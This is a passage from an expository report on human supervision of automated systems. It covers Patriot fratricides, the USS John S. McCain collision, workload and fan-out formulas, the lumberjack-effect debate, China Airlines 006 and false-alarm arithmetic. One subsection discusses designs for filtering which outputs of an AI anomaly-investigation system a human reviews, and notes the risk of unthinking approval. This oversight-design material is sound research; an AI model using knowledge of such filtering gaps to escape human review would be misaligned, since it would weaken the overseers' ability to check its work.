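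In the first incident, Patriot labelled a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mislabel tracks, but the Army had not included this in operator training. Patriot's culture, in a phrase Hawley quotes, stressed "trusting the system without question". The Tornado was lost mainly because Patriot mislabelled it and the crew had little reason or time to doubt the label. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the crew misunderstood what Patriot would do once they engaged.

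Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The engagement logic stayed in automatic mode, so returning a launcher to ready would let it fire. This sensible precaution required no new software, but it changed the effect of an ordinary command. This table shows the responses to a track labelled "ballistic missile".

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
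|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch (the situation before the order) |
| Ready | No launch until an operator authorises it (what the tactical director meant) | The first available launcher fires unless an operator stops it (what the system did) |

The second incident happened under this arrangement, as Hawley recounts in his 2017 history. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who was supervising several batteries from the battalion's command post, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused them to fire, and a missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

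In Degani and Heymann's terms, the machine had a state in which making a launcher ready would cause a launch, and the director's model apparently had no such state. Keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution stopped them from firing, but it also hid the only difference between the modes that mattered. The director would have correctly expected nothing to happen when a track appeared, and could have watched the console for hours without seeing any sign of the mismatch.

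Hawley gives two possible explanations for the order. The director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have known this but forgotten, under pressure, what "ready" would do in that mode. A formal check might have caught the first problem if the analyst had included the standby procedure, which commanders had only just introduced. It would have missed the second because it would have treated the director as knowing everything necessary.

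In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that there was no real object behind the track. In this later, more detailed account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead. Hawley never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. If the later account is right, better identification of aircraft on the crew's screens would probably not have saved the pilot, because the crew were not looking at a track of the F-18 when they fired.

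An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. It found that enough evidence was available at the time to end the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what became clear only later. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained and encouraged them to do.

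The board had a point, because an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was still a chance to save the aircraft after the mistaken order. But while the missile was in flight, the director would have had to take in an unexpected launch, work out that the track was false and order the abort. Whether that was realistic depends on what was on the screens, and Hawley does not describe the board's evidence. He was also not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992. Still, the reprimand fits poorly with the board's own conclusion about Patriot crews in general, that the Army had put people "trained to such a limited standard" in charge of a very lethal weapon.

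After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force took control of every Patriot shot, even those in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so this check effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Army later revised its training to include similar incidents.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The Patriot system did more than its director had ordered, whereas the destroyer USS John S. McCain did not respond when a sailor turned the wheel. The ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017 when its crew reported a loss of steering. A few minutes later the destroyer turned into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering had been available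 the whole time.

The McCain had received a new touch-screen bridge system the year before. The Navy wanted it partly because it let three sailors stand a watch on a bridge that sometimes held a dozen. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, found that the system had issued alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering. Many were false alarms. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the automated functions in crowded waters, and about 45 minutes before the collision he ordered the helmsman to switch the system to backup manual mode.

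This was much like the pilots' habit of switching to the simpler panel, which usually worked because the panel's modes mostly responded only to what the pilot entered. The McCain's backup mode also removed some of the automation, but it changed how steering control passed between stations too. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer control. In backup mode, any other station could take control by itself. The designers had a good reason to allow this, since sailors elsewhere could then steer without waiting for a response if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain did not realise that his more "manual" setting lacked the safeguard of requiring both stations to confirm a transfer.

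The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before, and he was struggling to manage both course and speed. The captain therefore ordered another sailor to take over the speed from the neighbouring lee helm station. During the change, the steering moved there too. The Diplomat (2017) reported that the helmsman had sent it there by accident, but the later NTSB findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reproduced in full, attribute the shift to a probable "unilateral transfer" from the lee helm. All three sailors involved denied touching any control that could have caused it, but the investigators found no malfunction in the system's logs.

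Both sailors' screens showed which station controlled the steering, but in small green text not much bigger than ordinary print, and neither sailor noticed it. The helmsman turned the wheel in both directions, and the ship did not respond. In the normal mode, he would have kept control of the steering until he gave it up. If he assumed this was still true, a fault was the only explanation. At 5:20:39 he reported a loss of steering, as his training required. Because of his report, everyone on the bridge looked for a broken part when they needed to find out which station had control.

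Nobody was applying the slight right rudder the ship needed to stay on course, so the bow began to swing left. A second mode confusion then made the turn much sharper. The McCain had two propeller shafts, and the software could link them so that one touch-screen slider changed both speeds. To hand over speed control, the sailor in charge had to transfer each shaft separately. He had transferred the left one when the steering alarm interrupted him. Somebody transferred the right one later, but by then the shafts were no longer linked. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that linked them again, but the Navy and the NTSB both concluded that they stayed unlinked.

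When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left shaft. Professional Mariner gives the shaft speeds as 44 revolutions per minute on the left and 87 on the right. The bridge team did not check how he had carried out the order. The NTSB also criticised touch screens for lacking the tactile and visual feedback of mechanical throttles, Riviera reported. With mechanical throttles, someone might have noticed that the two levers were in different positions.

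The captain later recalled that an indicator showed the rudders at zero while his ship turned hard to the left. His second-in-command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" The reading was correct, but it made no sense to anyone who thought the problem was in the steering. The false steering fault had given the crew an explanation for the turn, so they had less reason to look at the engines.

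According to The Diplomat, steering moved five times in two minutes between the wheel, the console beside it and an emergency station at the stern. Each move changed the system the crew were trying to diagnose. At one point the stern station briefly put the rudder to the left, which delayed the attempt to turn away. According to the Navy account quoted in Paradies (2017), the crew regained steering from the stern and matched the shafts about three minutes after the first alarm, too late to avoid the collision. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

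Pressing the emergency override button on the bridge would have returned steering control to the bridge crew, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have prevented the collision. *The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019), a blog post by an accident-analysis consultant, says the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. If so, he misunderstood the emergency control as well as the steering. A check of the kind Degani and Heymann proposed could have revealed both errors, provided the analyst based the user model on what sailors had actually learned.

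The crew had learned very little about the system. The NTSB found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and that the training did not ensure the crew could do it. Miller and colleagues found that the chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had himself received less than an hour of instruction. Several sailors had come from a cruiser without the new controls. Fatigue made matters worse, especially for the lee helmsman.

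The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* cites the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. It lists the backup mode as a contributing factor, along with the bridge team's loss of situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would come next) and their failure to follow emergency procedures. The NTSB also concluded that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely, but included this only in its findings, not in the statement of probable cause.

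The Navy put more of the blame on the crew. It charged the captain with homicide but dropped that charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A spokesman told ProPublica that the navigation system had not played a major role, and cited complacency and overconfidence. Yet the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the system's design among the failures.

Some of the criticism of the crew is fair. They did not warn nearby ships by radio, which the captain's standing orders required and which took no understanding of the software, and the captain had turned down advice to put extra sailors on watch. But these lapses do not explain why the crew thought the steering had failed. Better training might have helped the helmsman suspect that steering had been transferred to another station, though he would still have had to remember the rule in an emergency,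 which the Patriot director may have failed to do. A prominent sign showing which station had the steering would have relied less on memory. The Navy has since decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones, which addresses the mismatched shafts more directly than the apparent loss of steering.

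## How supervising automation uses up attention

The McCain's captain tried to relieve his struggling helmsman by giving the speed control to another sailor, but the touch-screen handover added work at a busy moment. Earl Wiener, the psychologist who surveyed the Boeing 757 pilots, called designs like this "clumsy automation", meaning automation that saves effort when the operator has little to do and adds effort when the operator is already busy.

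The usual example is the airliner's flight management computer. The crew enter a route at the gate, and the computer then flies the cruise, which took little work even without it. If a controller assigns a different runway near the destination, one of the pilots has to re-enter part of the arrival while the aircraft is descending, the radio is busy and other traffic is close. The computer may well reduce the total work of the flight, but it does so mostly when the pilots are not busy.

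Military work is often uneven in the same way. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes long periods of inactivity followed by short bursts in which decisions cannot wait. During a burst, the operator has to take in a lot of information while adjusting to a new situation. An added automation layer can make both phases worse, because it leaves the operator less to do in the quiet periods and adds one more thing to check during the bursts.

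### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the available time that an operator is busy. Someone who is busy for 42 minutes of an hour has a utilisation of 70%. Busy time includes noticing and thinking as well as pressing buttons.

The Tomahawk cruise missile provided an early military test. Controllers could not redirect older Tomahawks after launch, but they can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk in flight, so they now have to supervise it. Cummings calls this a major shift in what the operator has to do. She and Stephanie Guerlain built a two-screen simulation of the job and tested it on 42 US Navy personnel, who each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves. They had to reassign missiles to urgent targets, which appeared every four minutes at the slower tempo and every two minutes at the faster one. They also had secondary tasks, such as answering instant messages.

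At both tempos, controllers with 16 Tomahawk missiles did significantly worse than those with 8 or 12 and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline at about 16 or 17 aircraft, although they do a different job. Based on the Tomahawk results and related work, the researchers suggested that performance drops markedly above 70% utilisation.

It may seem odd that people run into trouble with 30% of their time free. Part of the reason is that requests do not arrive evenly. Suppose they arrive at random, and each takes a minute on average, with some taking much longer. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before the operator gets to a request is

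U / (1 − U) minutes

where U is the utilisation. At 50% the wait is one minute, at 70% it is 2.3 minutes, and at 90% it is 9 minutes. A new monitor that raised six more one-minute queries an hour would move an operator from 70% to 80% and lengthen the average wait to 4 minutes. Six minutes of extra work an hour sounds harmless, and for an operator at 30% it would be.

The 70% figure comes from a few simulated tasks, so it is better used as a warning sign than as a limit to design up to. Average utilisation can also hide periods of overload. One proposal for a more automated combat control system on the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines would cut the manpower from 48 people to 23, with an average utilisation of 34.1%. An operator with that average could be busy for about 20 seconds of every minute, or idle for most of the watch and overwhelmed when a torpedo appears.

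### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who worked on ground robots proposed a simple formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can supervise (60 + 15)/15 = 5 drones in rotation.

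A decision aid that suggests what to do with each drone might cut the interaction from 15 seconds to 12. But if the operator spends 8 seconds checking each suggestion, each visit takes 20 seconds, and the fan-out falls to (60 + 20)/20 = 4. Even though the aid works as designed, the operator can supervise fewer drones with it than without it.

| | Neglect time | Time per visit | Fan-out | Drones at 70% utilisation |
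|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 s | 15 s | 5 | 3 |
| Aid, suggestions accepted unchecked | 60 s | 12 s | 6 | 4 |
| Aid, suggestions checked | 60 s | 20 s | 4 | 2 |

An operator who supervises as many drones as the fan-out allows is busy all the time, so the last column, which limits utilisation to 70%, is the fan-out multiplied by 0.7 and rounded down.

The aid saves 3 seconds per visit, so it helps only if checking its advice takes less than 3 seconds or if the advice lets the drones fly longer unattended. With 20-second visits, the neglect time would have to rise from 60 to 80 seconds before the operator could handle five drones again. The middle row shows why people stop checking. An operator who accepts the aid's advice unchecked can handle six drones, and a commander who counts only drones would call that a success until the aid gave bad advice.

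The formula assumes identical, independent machines and an operator who notices every problem immediately and never has two at the same time. Faults in shared equipment break these assumptions. If a bad navigation signal upsets all five drones together, their neglect time ends at the same moment, and the last one waits a minute even if the operator needs only the usual 15 seconds for each of the others. A strange fault will probably take longer than 15 seconds per drone.

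Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the missing delays. Their version is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In the example without the aid, 15 seconds of waiting would reduce the fan-out from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

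They measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person flew two half-hour missions, with 7 unexpected changes of plan in one and 13 in the other. The experimenters compared four versions of the planning display, with three people using each:

- The "manual" version listed the schedule in a table.
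- The "passive" version drew the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The "active" version also searched the timeline for busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. The average delay was 264 seconds from unnoticed problems, 82 seconds from dealing with a drone and 35 seconds from queueing. Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop was with the superactive version, which took over most of the routine work.

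The active version was meant to protect the operator from overload. In the harder mission, however, its users had longer queues than users of the superactive version, and about the same as users of the plain table. They had become absorbed in the warnings and used every free moment to work on the busy periods that the computer predicted, while drones that needed help went unnoticed. The computer's suggestions also sometimes fixed one conflict by creating another.

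With three people per display, one unusual participant could have produced much of this, and Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small numbers limit how far the results generalise. The mechanism is still plausible, and designers could easily miss it because each suggestion looks helpful when they test it alone. The superactive version's good results also need careful interpretation, because the experiment scored how promptly the operator dealt with drones, and a system that fires by default, as Patriot does in automatic mode, will do well on promptness.

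### Supervising AI agents

AI systems that explain their conclusions have given supervisors something new to check. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a scenario in which a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans weapon use, also watches over a network of nearly a thousand computers and other devices. An AI system helps by investigating anomalies, and it writes out its reasoning step by step, faster than anyone can read it.

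The usual solution is to send a person only the cases that the AI system rates as risky or uncertain. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes the reviewer is equally able to cope at all times. They propose estimating the technician's load from data the submarine already records. Load would count as high when the submarine is tracking more than 15 contacts, is running at periscope depth, or has made three manoeuvres within an hour. Earlier researchers tried to measure load from brain activity or heart rate, but body sensors are impractical on a submarine watch.

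As the estimated load rises, the software would handle more cases itself and show the technician one highlighted step instead of a full explanation. It would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to a cyberattack, mainly from whether its communications links are active. When exposure is high, it would send more cases for human review. When the submarine can communicate, a team on shore could do some of the reviews.

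Nobody has yet tested this proposal on people. Its central assumption, that a ship's surroundings predict how well its crew will review AI output, could be wrong. The designers acknowledge that people who see fewer cases under pressure may start approving them without thought, so they would record every hidden case and make the technician review some at random.

When something breaks, the engine that filters the cases adds a further problem because it is itself an automation layer, with modes that change with depth and traffic. A large number of alerts is a burden, but a filter that changes its threshold also makes the absence of alerts harder to interpret. A technician looking at a short list would have to work out whether little was wrong or whether the software had withheld alerts because its estimate of the technician's workload was high. The design includes a display of the estimated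 load, which would help if the technician remembered to check it.

### Too little to do

Supervisors can also have too little to do. Hawley and colleagues write that designers look for overload first, although underload can be even more troublesome. Research on underload goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied it for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War after radar operators on long patrols had missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

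Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had nothing else to do, modern supervisors usually find other activities. In an MIT experiment on controlling a network of unmanned vehicles, people with very little required work kept themselves busier than the task demanded, and still spent most of their time distracted. The distraction did not necessarily hurt their overall results, though those who stayed focused on the task did better. Quiet hours therefore make it harder to predict what an operator will be attending to when the first sign of a fault appears.

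People who have been watching automation instead of controlling a process are slower or worse at detecting problems and taking over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and boredom is only part of the cause. In the late 1970s, Wickens and Kessel had people either steer a marker to keep it on a moving target or watch an autopilot do so. At unpredictable moments, the experimenters changed how the system responded to its controls, and participants had to report the change. Those who were steering noticed it sooner, apparently because they could feel the difference through the control stick as well as see it. In a later experiment, people who had first practised steering were better at spotting failures when they switched to watching.

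These sessions were short, and the participants knew that failures were coming, so ordinary inattention can't explain the gap. An operator who only watches gets less information than one who steers. But steering takes effort, and Ephrath and Young's simulator results suggested that in a busy cockpit this effort can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people supervise automation while doing other work. They gave 24 people without pilot training a simplified flight task. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another. The constant group caught about 33% of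 the malfunctions the system missed, compared with 82% in the variable group. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all of them.

The participants could therefore see the malfunctions, but they had put their attention elsewhere, which was sensible as long as the automation seemed steady. Operators supervised a layer more carefully when it failed erratically, which is awkward for anyone who wants dependable equipment. The result also suggests that a crew will pay least attention to a layer that has behaved the same way for months. Still, the automation in this experiment failed far more often than a fielded weapon should, and the participants had only a few hours of experience with it.

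Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether the amount of automation matters. Participants made route decisions for a simulated car trip under five conditions, ranging from no help, through advice and approval, to a computer that decided everything. When the computer stopped working, people who had been under full automation took longest to make their next decisions and had the poorest understanding of the situation. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but they lacked a sense of what those facts meant for the choice, presumably because they had not been choosing. Automation also did not make the work feel any easier in this experiment.

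### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each of which had tested at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given job, or if it went beyond gathering and interpreting information to choosing and carrying out actions. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the rankings match, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.

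| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as the person reports it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally went with better routine results and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse takeovers and poorer awareness. Wickens called this the "lumberjack effect", because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Results varied a lot around these averages, especially for workload, where six experiments found a reduction, four found no effect and two found a large increase. Research on partly automated cars is similarly mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found about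 the same workload as in manual driving.

The meta-analysis also suggested that the danger begins when automation chooses the action as well as supplying information. Six of the experiments compared these two levels of automation, and among them the link with poor takeovers was far stronger, at −0.90. However, only two of the six measured takeover performance, and members of the meta-analysis team had carried out both. Automating the analysis and leaving the choice to people is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for a sharp boundary between the two is much weaker than −0.90 makes it look.

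*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, a 2014 study using a weapon-release simulation, offers some support. Pilots either did everything themselves, kept the decision to release the weapon while the computer found and identified the target, or left it all to the computer. They steered less accurately when they did everything themselves, but they responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the release decision than when the computer made it. This would be an argument for using Patriot's semi-automatic mode, at least against aircraft, where there is time to use it.

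### The nuclear control-room experiment

Most people in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to professionals. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed operating crews worked in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews tested the pressure relief system under four conditions, ranging from a manual procedure to one that a computer largely carried out.

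The crews opened and closed a series of valves, and one relief valve stuck open. They had to find another way to shut that line. Later in the session the reactor ran into trouble, and the stuck valve created a risk of cooling it too quickly and losing coolant. Crews varied in how soon they found the solution, and some never did.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no difference in workload or in how crews handled the stuck valve as automation increased, and the crews' awareness of the plant improved. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse and understood the plant less well. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple laboratory tasks.

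Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) based this view on more than one experiment. Their paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also describes a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, with operators stepping in when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data, video and interviews for crews that had fallen out of the loop, and found 17 probable cases. After process experts had examined these, the researchers concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred.

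Another of their studies tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. The researchers counted active controllers, interlocks and automatic programs, and measured how long each one ran. They could get almost any ranking, depending on which measures they used. This is a serious practical objection because real control rooms and missile batteries contain many automatic functions at different levels. A designer who wants to apply the lumberjack effect must first decide what "more automation" means for the whole stack.

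Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to the 2020 study. They pointed out that the valve had failed, while the computer guiding the crew kept working. Such an aid might well help a crew manage a fault, but the lumberjack effect concerns people who have to cope when the automation itself fails or gives bad advice.

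They also criticised the awareness measure, which was based on asking operators after the session how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues thought more weight should be given to the operators' own reports of feeling more out of the loop with more automation. With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real difference. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off in either direction.

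The objection about sample size is now somewhat weaker, because Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more test scenarios. This gave them a good chance of detecting an effect, and they again found none on response time or performance. Both sides' arguments about awareness are weak. The questionnaire did not cover the current state of the plant, but the meta-analysis had included a wide range of indirect measures, such as counts of operators' errors.

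The point about what failed matters more, and Wickens and colleagues seem to be right about it. The nuclear experiment shows that good crews with a working aid can deal with broken equipment, but it gives little evidence of how the same crews would do with a broken aid. The two kinds of failure were not fully separate, though, because the stuck valve also stopped the automatic procedure from moving to its next step. The crew lost some of the aid's help, but they could see that it had stopped, which is much easier to handle than an aid that continues and is wrong.

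Jamieson and Skraaning also listed six studies in realistic settings, with pilots, air traffic controllers, military personnel and reactor operators. None of those that measured takeover performance or awareness found that it got worse with more automation. However, Jamieson and Skraaning scored a study as zero if it found no statistically significant effect, and small studies often miss real effects. The list includes the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, which had three people per display. Six studies that small could all score zero even if the lumberjack effect were real.

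Railway signallers have also done well with automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that their workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. It also found that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit, possibly with less cost and complexity.

### What the dispute means for military crews

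Neither side has tested the case that matters most for air defence, in which a well-trained crew under severe time pressure uses automation that is wrong but appears to be working. The laboratory experiments tested novices with failing automation. The nuclear experiments used expert operators, but the aid did not mislead them and they had minutes rather than seconds to respond.

Patriot's failures in 2003 were closer to the laboratory case, because the automation itself was wrong and the crews had limited training, so the nuclear results are no reason for confidence in those crews. The results do suggest that the Army could reduce the problem by training people to the standard of a reactor crew, who practise on faults in a full simulator and have colleagues beside them to notice what they miss. The experiments can't show how much of the nuclear crews' success came from their training and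 how much from the time they had.

Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each one, so the uncertainty does not justify giving crews less automation in every case. The case for keeping people involved is stronger against aircraft, because crews more often have a few extra seconds.

A missile crew that sees a strange track has a further disadvantage that none of these experiments reproduced, because it does not know whether the track is real or whether the radar, the tracker or the identification logic has gone wrong. The participants in the experiments knew what to watch, whether it was a set of gauges or a plant with a known test procedure. If the crew has spent the past several hours watching correct labels, it has also had little practice in questioning them. An armed force could test how much this impairs fault diagnosis by running its own crews through a long, uneventful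 simulator exercise in which one layer eventually produces an error without warning.

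## Hidden faults and floods of alarms

An attentive operator might question a wrong label on a radar track, because the label is at least visible. Other faults stay hidden because, as Bainbridge warned, the automation compensates for them until it can correct no further. Engineers usually respond by adding monitors and alarms, but these can give the operator far more warnings than there are faults.

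### Masking and its limit

Suppose a failed engine tends to roll an aircraft to the right, and the autopilot turns the control wheel to the left to keep the wings level. Let d be the wheel angle that would cancel the roll completely, and let L be the largest angle the autopilot can apply. The part that remains uncorrected is

max(0, d − L)

This is zero for every value of d up to L. The aircraft flies just as level when the autopilot is using all of its available correction as when it is using a tenth, so a pilot who looks only at the aircraft's attitude can't tell these situations apart. Disconnecting the autopilot at the limit also removes the whole correction at once, so the pilot takes over an aircraft that immediately needs a wheel angle of L or more.

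A vote among redundant sensors also masks faults. With the three-out-of-five vote described earlier, two sensors can fail without affecting the output. Unless the computer reports the disagreement, the crew will think they have two sensors to spare when they have none.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco. Two automatic systems were flying it. A performance management system controlled thrust and altitude, and an autopilot kept the aircraft on course. The autopilot could bank the aircraft with the control surfaces on the wings but could not use the rudder.

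The trouble began in light turbulence, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The management system throttled back all four engines when the airspeed rose, then moved the throttles forward when it fell. Three engines sped up, but the fourth, the outer engine on the right wing, stayed near idle. Investigators later found about four thousandths of an inch of wear in its fuel control, which would have made it accelerate more slowly than the others. The engines also supplied compressed air to the cabin. The three faster engines soon closed their high-pressure air valves, as designed, which probably left the slow engine supplying most of the air. The extra load kept it from speeding up at all.

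The flight engineer tried to revive the engine, but it went out completely at 10:12:42. With two engines pushing on the left side and one on the right, the aircraft turned and rolled to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the captain did not use it and left the autopilot on. The autopilot therefore had to keep the wings level with the control wheel alone, and had to turn it further as the aircraft slowed.

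| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Over the first 73 seconds covered by the table, the wheel turned by 16 degrees while the bank changed by about one degree. The wheel's movement and the falling airspeed were the only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not have his hands on the wheel.

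The captain was watching the airspeed, which fell from 251 knots to 221. He switched off the management system to lower the nose through the autopilot, and when that worked too slowly, he disconnected the autopilot to do it by hand. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds and then turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft rolled onto its back, pitched down until its nose was 68 degrees below the horizon, and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. The dive seriously injured two people and broke large pieces off the tail.

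During the dive, the crew diagnosed faults that did not exist. The captain and first officer saw their attitude indicators swing to extreme positions and decided that the instruments had failed, although the standby indicator matched theirs and none of the three showed a failure flag. The flight engineer saw low readings on the other three engines and concluded that they had gone out too. The NTSB found that these engines had been running near idle, where they respond slowly at high altitude. The aircraft still had electrical power, which engines turning only in the wind could not have supplied, but by then the forces of the dive had pinned the engineer's head against the central pedestal.

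The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Much of this criticism is fair. Boeing trained pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. The captain had more than three minutes to do so, and crews on two flights earlier that week had lost thrust on the same engine without losing control. It was past 2 a.m. in Taipei, but the NTSB did not think fatigue explained the captain's errors.

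Still, the procedure worked only if the captain remembered it, because the cockpit gave him no clear sign that he needed it. A light warning that the autopilot had hit its limit would have come on 50 seconds before the bank reached 23 degrees. The NTSB's report made no recommendations.

### One fault, many warnings

Each warning light of this kind is easy to justify, but the functions that the lights monitor depend on one another, so one fault can trigger several warnings. Suppose the power supply to the radar dips in the example air-defence stack. The power monitor raises a warning, the tracker reports lost tracks, the identification function reports missing data, and the network reports that one of its radars has dropped out. Adding a monitor to the engagement logic would give the operator a fifth warning about the same fault.

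The count can also be too low. If the tracker now develops its own fault, the operator sees no change because its warning is already on. The number of warnings depends mostly on how many monitored functions rely on the broken part, so it is a poor guide to how many parts are broken.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Monitors also sound when nothing is wrong. Suppose a system has 20 monitors, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every time it runs a check. The chance that at least one of them sounds in a given round of checks is

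1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Nearly one round in five therefore produces at least one false alarm, although each monitor rarely raises one. If the system runs a round every minute, the operator gets an average of 12 false alarms an hour. To bring the whole system's chance of a false alarm back down to 1% per round, the designers would have to cut each monitor's rate to about 0.05%.

The 18% figure assumes that the monitors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not change the chance of a false alarm from another. Monitors in a layered system often share a sensor or a power supply, so they are seldom fully independent. At the other extreme, all 20 might react to the same disturbance. The chance of a false alarm would then be only 1% per round, but all 20 monitors would sound together. There would still be an average of 12 false alarms an hour, but they would come in bursts of 20,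 about every 100 minutes. An operator could easily mistake such a burst for a major failure.

Even a single accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms if the fault it looks for is rare. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of faults and give a false alarm in 1% of the checks where there is no fault. If the fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, 100,000 checks would on average give these results:

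| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Monitor stays silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Of the monitor's 1,098 alarms, 99 (about 9%) indicate a real fault. Detecting every fault would barely change this share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. When the monitor is silent, there is almost never a fault.

If a second monitor of the same quality were added and its errors were independent of the first one's, a fault would be present about 91% of the time when both alarms sounded. If both monitors depended on the same bad sensor, the second alarm would add no information, and the figure would stay at 9%. The operator hears two alarms in both cases and needs to know how the monitors are connected to judge how likely a fault is.

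Designers accept many false alarms because a missed fault usually does much more harm than an unnecessary check. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, ten false alarms for each real one are worth accepting. This reasoning holds only if people keep checking the system when an alarm sounds.

### The cry-wolf effect

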